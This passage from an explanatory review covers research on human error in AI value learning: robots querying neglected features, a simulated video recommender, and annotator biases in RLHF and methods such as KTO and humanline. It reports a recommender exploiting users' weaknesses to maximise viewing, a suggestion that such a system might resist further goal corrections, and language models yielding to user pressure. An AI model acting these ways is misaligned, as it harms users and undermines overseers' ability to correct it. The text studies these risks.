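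The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulations with one neglected feature, this advice helped for the first few questions, but results then got worse. The simulated person was judging paths by that feature alone, so the robot could not learn from the answers how to balance it against the others.

In a study with twelve people, both the corrected starting point and the advice improved the results, and they worked best together. The advice also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether it could find them. If the robot wrongly classes a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate. Participants were also conveying goals the researchers had assigned. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, and this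 could be harder for people expressing their own values.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the language model that excludes irrelevant features introduces a normative assumption. It was told to exclude a feature if it was unclear whether ignoring that feature would matter to a typical person. The robot might therefore never ask someone about an unusual concern, such as keeping the cup away from a particular bowl. Asking people first which features matter to them would reduce this risk, and Merker and colleagues suggest this as an extension.

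### What each design needs from the evidence

None of the designs removes the need to know the form, size, spread and range of human error, but they get this knowledge in different ways:

| Design | Form | Size | Spread between people | Range of situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biases | Designers supply it | Estimated from choices, within limits that designers set | Would improve the learner's starting assumptions | Designers must know which biases could apply |
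| Limited attention | Designers supply it | Estimated from tasks with known goals | Estimated for each person | Habits must carry over to tasks with unknown goals |
| Learned planner | Learned from demonstrations | Learned from demonstrations | Ignored if people's records are pooled | The person must plan the same way in every task |
| Comparison of demonstrators | Designers supply it: noise and a misjudged reward | Estimated, except for any error that everyone shares | Estimated for each person | Errors must stay the same across a person's demonstrations |
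| General predictor | Learned from other people's choices | Learned from other people's choices | Needs earlier choices by the same person | Reliable only for tasks like those in its training data |
| Questions | Designers supply it: neglect of some features | Set to high or low attention | Checked for each person | Checked for each task |

Asking people questions requires the least laboratory evidence, but the robot studies cover only people who know what they want and fail to show it. A person who underestimates how long a paper will take could answer every question sincerely and still mislead the learner. Designers can combine the approaches. For example, a system could start from laboratory figures, estimate how the individual differs from them, and ask questions when the remaining explanations of the person's behaviour would lead to different actions.

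### The risk of exploitation

A system that can recognise people's errors can also take advantage of them. For this reason, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* that knowledge of human irrationality is more dangerous than knowledge of human values. A system that knows only people's weaknesses can exploit them to get cooperation, whereas one that knows only what people want has to offer them something they value in return.

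They illustrate the argument with a simulated video recommender. Every day it picks one of 1,000 videos and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys, such as genre, and five relate to tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes a video is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only the preferences affect what the video is worth to the user, which is 10 − 100Δ_R². A value of zero is as good as whatever else the user would have done with the time.

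Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.07 and Δ_p² = 0.71. The user finishes it 46% of the time, and it is worth 3 to them. Another has Δ_R² = 0.12 and Δ_p² = 0.14, and the user finishes it 77% of the time, although it is worth −2 to them. A recommender that is rewarded for finished videos picks the second.

The simulations gave similar averages over 150 users. Users finished about 77% of the videos from a recommender given both their preferences and their weaknesses, but it left them worse off by about 2.4 per video. They finished only 46% from a recommender that always picked the video closest to their preferences, but it left them better off by about 3. Among the recommenders designed to maximise viewing, the one that started with only the user's preferences did the least harm.

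Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from them. They also cite an experiment in which some people clicked more because they could not find what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the search worse.

Gorman and Armstrong's simulation suggests that withholding evidence on bias from a recommender only delays its exploitation of users. The recommenders that began without knowing the user's weaknesses learned them from which videos people finished, and came to behave like the recommender that had known everything from the start. The delay could still be useful. Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to correct a system's goals in stages, and a system that learned to manipulate people before the corrections were complete might resist further ones.

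The harm in the simulation also depends on the recommender's goal. Information that cliffhangers keep somebody watching is dangerous in a system rewarded for viewing time, but would help a system designed to give the resulting hours less weight when estimating what the person enjoys. This argument is weaker while the system is still learning what people value, because it may already be acting on a wrong estimate.

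It is also unclear how a system could learn values directly. Choices, ratings and answers to questions all contain human errors, and Armstrong's own theorem shows that behaviour cannot reveal values without assumptions about those errors. Gorman and Armstrong accept that designers have to supply such assumptions, but designers could limit which systems receive the resulting knowledge. One system could use the model of human error to estimate a person's reward function and pass only the estimate to a second system that acts on it. The second system would start out like the recommender that knew only preferences. To keep it from learning people's weaknesses itself, designers would also have to avoid rewarding it for clicks, viewing time or anything else that people's errors can increase.

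## Errors in the human judgements that train language models

Companies that build language models pay people, known as annotators, to judge the models' answers, and train the models to give answers that annotators prefer. A model can therefore learn an error that many annotators share. Some researchers try to keep these errors out of training, while others deliberately build human biases into the training method and report that this produces better models.

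### From written answers to a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then traditionally train it in two more stages (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). In the first of these, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate suitable answers to instructions. For early models, people wrote most of these answers as demonstrations, and the models could copy any mistakes in them.

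In the second stage, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt *x* and picks the better one. A reward model, which gives each answer *y* a score *r(x, y)*, learns from many such choices by minimising the average of

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(x,\,y_w)\, -\, r(x,\,y_l))}}$$

where *y_w* is the answer the annotator chose and *y_l* the one they rejected. This is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, with a single β, normally 1, for every annotator and every comparison. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier version. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula but trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

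Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that annotators in Anthropic's early work marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which of the two answers they preferred. A single training label therefore doesn't show whether the annotator was sure or nearly indifferent. The chosen answer may also be wrong, because it only had to be better than the other one.

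Training can turn a small shared bias into a large change in behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace the steps. If the penalty has strength η and training works perfectly, the final model gives answer *y* with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

where π_ref is the earlier version. Suppose annotators would be evenly split between two answers, but a bias moves the split to 53% against 47%. The reward model fits this with a gap of log(53/47), or 0.12. If η is 0.1, the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3. Real training stops short of this ideal, so the actual effect needs measuring.

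### How much of the data is still human

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models' preference data is not publicly known, and that no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He puts the cost of a small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, with delivery typically over six weeks. Many new teams use another language model to judge responses instead.

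That became practical only with models as capable as GPT-4, according to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, because earlier ones were too unreliable. People still write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning also says people remain crucial for establishing correct answers and designing evaluations. It describes human data as high in noise but low in bias. If that were true of preference labels in general, developers could deal with most annotator error by collecting more labels.

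Using a model as the judge does not remove all human error, because the judge has learned from human writing and often from human preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a tendency in a judge's answers could pass into the labels it produces, and from there to a model that no annotator assessed.

### Annotators who do not notice a swap

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

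Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people did not object to any. One person had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. This person then praised the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate when shown it.

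The reasons people gave make the result less dramatic. In 35% of the swaps, the reasons matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so people seem to have remembered something about it. In 21% the reasons matched the substituted answer, and in 36% they were too vague to match either. Language models did most of this classification, and Wu says that human checks would strengthen it.

The experiment suggests that many of the preferences were weakly held, but it also does not measure how many of the original labels were wrong. The swap came after the choice, so someone could pick the better answer for a good reason, skim the next page, and be counted as missing the swap. Ordinary annotation involves no swap, and professional systems often keep both answers in view, whereas Wu's page showed only one.

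Agreement between annotators is more direct evidence. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. The dataset's own researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time. Wu takes the 63% to mean that 10–15% of the labels are noise, but the share of noisy labels could be higher. If every pair has a better answer, and two people independently miss it equally often, 63% agreement means each misses it about a quarter of the time. At 56.1% agreement, each would miss it about a third of the time. Some of the disagreement could instead reflect different values, or pairs in which neither answer is better.

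Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. When falsely but calmly told that they had chosen the other answer, nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. They resisted largely because they could see their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The models gave in far more often under pressure. When the user correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models with a valid test. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

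### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To see how much label error a reward model can tolerate, Wu reversed labels at random in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 32.6%. Agreement with annotators on new pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, barely changed until the corruption was severe.

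The Boltzmann formula explains most of this. Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B, so annotators choose it 73% of the time. Reversing a share *s* of the labels changes the recorded rate to 0.73(1 − *s*) + 0.27*s*. The rate moves towards 50% but stays above it as long as *s* is below one half. The table sets the gap a learner would infer for this pair beside the loss of accuracy that Wu measured in the smaller model:

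| Labels reversed at random | Recorded preference for A | Inferred gap (truth: 1) | Fall in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

For this pair, the score gap halves at about 23%, which lies between Wu's two figures. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random reversals mostly don't change that, so the stable accuracy partly reflects real robustness. The smaller gaps still matter because they push the language model less strongly away from its earlier version.

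Errors do more damage when they are concentrated in close calls. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, but this time chose either the pairs with the largest score gaps (the clear cases) or those with the smallest (the close calls). Reversing the clear cases changed the smaller model's preference on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the close calls changed it on 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. We would also expect annotators to make the most mistakes on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while an annotator who was merely unsure would still get some right.

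Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Picking with an uncorrupted model raised this score by 0.335, but picking with a model trained with half the labels reversed did not raise it. The second model's own scores still kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

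A bias that annotators share is even harder to detect, because the test labels usually contain it too. A reward model that learns the bias will agree with those labels more often, so its measured accuracy will rise. Even large mechanical errors can go unnoticed. Wu mentions a bug in the scores of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only when they inspected the data months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

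### Length, agreement and stress

Lambert lists several biases that pass from annotators to models. Annotators can favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, good openings, and answers that agree with or flatter the user. He does not say how large these effects are, but says developers can detect and reduce length and formatting biases more easily than a preference for agreement.

With the original labels, Wu measured a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. This correlation may not be a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. It rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed, even though random reversals don't favour longer answers. The reward model seems to rely more on length when the labels contain less information about quality, so random annotator error can produce a systematic bias in the model.

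Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This preference is more clearly an error when the view is false, though an annotator who shares the false view may be choosing sincerely. Lambert describes a possible remedy, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, in which one person writes the prompt and another judges the answers, so that the judge has no stake in hearing that the prompt was right. But this makes long conversations hard to collect, because the writer has to wait for the judge before sending the next message. There is weaker evidence that annotators favour confident answers. The participant who praised the false claim about Lucifer may have been swayed by its assured tone, but a single case can't show how often annotators choose confidence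 over truth.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that an annotator's state of mind can also bias labels. They suggest that people under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that ask questions or suggest professional help. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from people under such stress, and the stress raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall rate of choosing it rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the rise is 3 percentage points, the same size as the shift in the worked example of amplification.

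Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. It could also give false confidence, because annotators who work for the same firm on similar material may make the same mistakes. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent people.

So far this is a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who screen violent and abusive content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that annotators who compare answers undergo the same change or that it affects their labels. The values of *f* and δ are illustrations. Their planned pilot would give three versions of an open model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure features of the answers, such as how early validation appears.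 The pilot would test whether these features can be measured reliably, but it could not show that stressed annotators caused them. The most direct test would check whether an annotator's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, but only companies hold the records needed for this.

Even a positive result would not settle what counts as an error. Spending hours reading about distress may impair annotators' judgement, or it may help them understand what a distressed person needs. The same question arises with the hungry workers who chose snacks.

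### Lowering β for suspect comparisons

Horter and colleagues try to identify biased choices and reduce their influence. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The threshold θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30. A choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with *D* = 0.6 gets 0.002, so β is close to either 1 or 0 for most values of *D*.

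As in the choice between A and B, separate values of β can correct a bias that most annotators share, which no single positive value can do. Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and a fourth chooses the correct one. With β = 1 for everybody, the reward model scores the correct answer 1.1 lower than the biased one. If the judge assigns *D* = 0.6 to the three biased choices and 0.2 to the fourth, the best fit scores the correct answer 5.6 higher. The method nearly ignores the three biased choices and relies on the fourth, rather than working out what the three would have chosen without the bias. It therefore needs at least some annotators to get the answer right.

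β also has to depend on the choice a person made, not just on the question. A model trained with β based only on whether a question was likely to trigger a bias gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% when β was based only on the assessment of the choice. A tricky question lowers β equally for people who fall for it and people who don't, so the model still learns the majority's answer.

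They used two datasets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 cases and 30 biases, from which they dropped stereotyping as a social bias. They reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer. The annotators were simulated: by default, the training data contained three labels in favour of the biased answer for every label in favour of the correct one. The table shows how often the language model gave the correct answer on CogBias after training:

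| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β = 1 | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model was right 42.4% of the time. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1. On BRU, with three biased labels to every unbiased one, the adjusted model was right 49.2% of the time and the models with fixed values about 10%. But the BRU test had only 21 questions, and the adjusted model's 8.3-point lead over the model before training could be due to chance. After training on CogBias, the adjusted model scored about as well as before on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness.

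The results show that the correction works when the judge can recognise the bias and the annotators behave like the simulated ones. Real annotators do not choose between one answer known to be correct and another written to show a single bias. We also don't know how often real labels contain such errors.

### Where the judge gets its standard

On CogBias, the judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model that labelled the more biased of two answers. It consistently got some types of bias backwards, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each of the 29 types, 580 in total, to find these cases and reverse its judgements. They also chose *k* and θ by how well the resulting model separated correct from biased answers in a validation set. What counts as an error therefore depends on the judge, the people who wrote the calibration labels, and the datasets' definitions of a correct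 answer.

The gain from the method depended heavily on how accurately the judge handled each type of bias. Accuracy after training was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 types of bias in which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four in which it was right less than 55% of the time. Where the judge identifies the better answer that reliably, a developer could train on its verdicts instead. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, so their results don't show how much the annotators' labels added to the judge's verdicts.

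For the Linda problem, the standard is a law of probability that few people would dispute, but other cases are less clear. Suppose an annotator prefers the answer that advises a user to turn down an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. The judge could label this loss aversion and set β near zero, or treat it as sensible caution. Somebody has to decide which verdict is right before anyone can calibrate the judge.

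Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found them to be less rational. This is a good defence for errors of logic, but a weak one for attitudes to risk or delay, where departing from the rule may not be a mistake. The calibration labels are normative assumptions in a form that designers can inspect, which is better than leaving them implicit. Designers could correct only the biases that the annotators themselves would disown.

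### Biases built into the training objective

Ethayarajh and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), borrows prospect theory's value function and its reference point. It needs only a mark of good or bad for each answer instead of a comparison. The outcome is how much more probable the answer has become during training:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

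The reference point *z₀* is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its earlier version. Training then maximises

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(b\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(b\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve, *b* controls how quickly it flattens, and the two λs set the weight on good and bad answers.

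KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one starting model, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with DPO's 40.0%. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4 percentage points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with one that bends only one way lowered it by 11.

These results do not show that the model benefits from human loss aversion. By default, both λs are 1, so loss aversion is left out. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to the ratio of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses, the mathematics score fell to 47.0% and the score on a set of difficult general tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. For balanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers equal or slightly greater weight, but they suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as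 avoiding toxic language.

The S-shape may help for a reason unrelated to human psychology. The curve is flat at both ends, so an answer to which the model already gives a very high or very low probability has little effect on training. If annotators marked an answer as good but the model gives it a very low probability, the label may be a mistake, and KTO largely ignores it. But the label may also be correct but hard to learn, and KTO largely ignores it in that case too.

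KTO left out the other half of prospect theory, the weighting of probabilities, because people never see the full range of answers a model could give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it in *Humanline* to explain why models learn better online, from their own fresh answers, than offline, from a fixed dataset. They propose that people misjudge what a model is likely to produce, overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes, and that online training happens to come closer to this distorted picture. They prove that clipping, which common online methods use to keep training stable, is a special case of selecting data to match the distortion.

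Humanline adds two steps to an existing method:

1. Every few steps, replace the earlier version of the model used for comparison with a more recent one.
2. For each word or part of a word, limit the ratio between the current model's probability and the earlier version's to a fixed range. The best range for following instructions was 0.22 to 4.48.

In instruction-following tests, models trained online beat a leading model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline, and adding humanline to offline training closed the gap. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports win rates of just over 15% for ordinary offline training and roughly 25% with humanline. With one training method, the humanline version was more than six times faster than the online version. In mathematics, training with humanline reached the same 59.3% accuracy as online training while collecting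 new answers 64 times less often. The fixed data had to be good, and Liu and colleagues say the match with online training is a pattern they observed and is not guaranteed.

Most of the improvement came from the first step, which updates the point of comparison, but the second step, which represents the weighting of probabilities, was still needed to close the gap. The best limits were symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the researchers chose them for performance, not from measurements of how people perceive a model's answers. They acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over from money to text. Humanline's success in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how people feel, also suggests that the method may work mainly by making training more stable.

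### Why one method removes biases and another uses them

Horter and colleagues treat an annotator's choice as evidence about which answer is better, so a bias makes the evidence less reliable. KTO and humanline instead aim to maximise the value experienced by the person who receives the answer. If people experience outcomes through a distorted sense of gains and probabilities, the objective has to include that distortion. For example, an adviser who counts loss aversion as an error would recommend a bet with an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, while one who counts it as part of how the client will feel would advise against it.

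In practice, the methods conflict less than this suggests, because they apply psychology to different things:

| Method | What the psychology describes | Where its settings come from | Effect when most labels share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horter and colleagues | Errors in the annotator's choice | A judge, calibration labels and validation examples | Follows the minority if the judge recognises the bias |
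| KTO | How a person values a change in an answer's probability | A curve adapted from prospect theory, tuned for performance | Follows the majority |
| Humanline | How a person perceives the probability of an answer | Limits tuned for performance | Leaves the biased labels in place |

The entry for KTO follows from a theorem in the original paper. When annotators disagree about two answers, and good and bad answers have equal weight, KTO makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage over DPO, which in some conditions can favour the minority's choice. It is an advantage if the minority made random errors, but with Horter's simulated annotators, three quarters of whom choose the biased answer, KTO would teach the model the bias.

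Designers could use both approaches, first discounting the labels that a judge considers biased and then training on the rest with KTO or humanline. The judge would still determine which human preferences the model learned, and the prospect-theory formulas would affect how it learned from the remaining labels.
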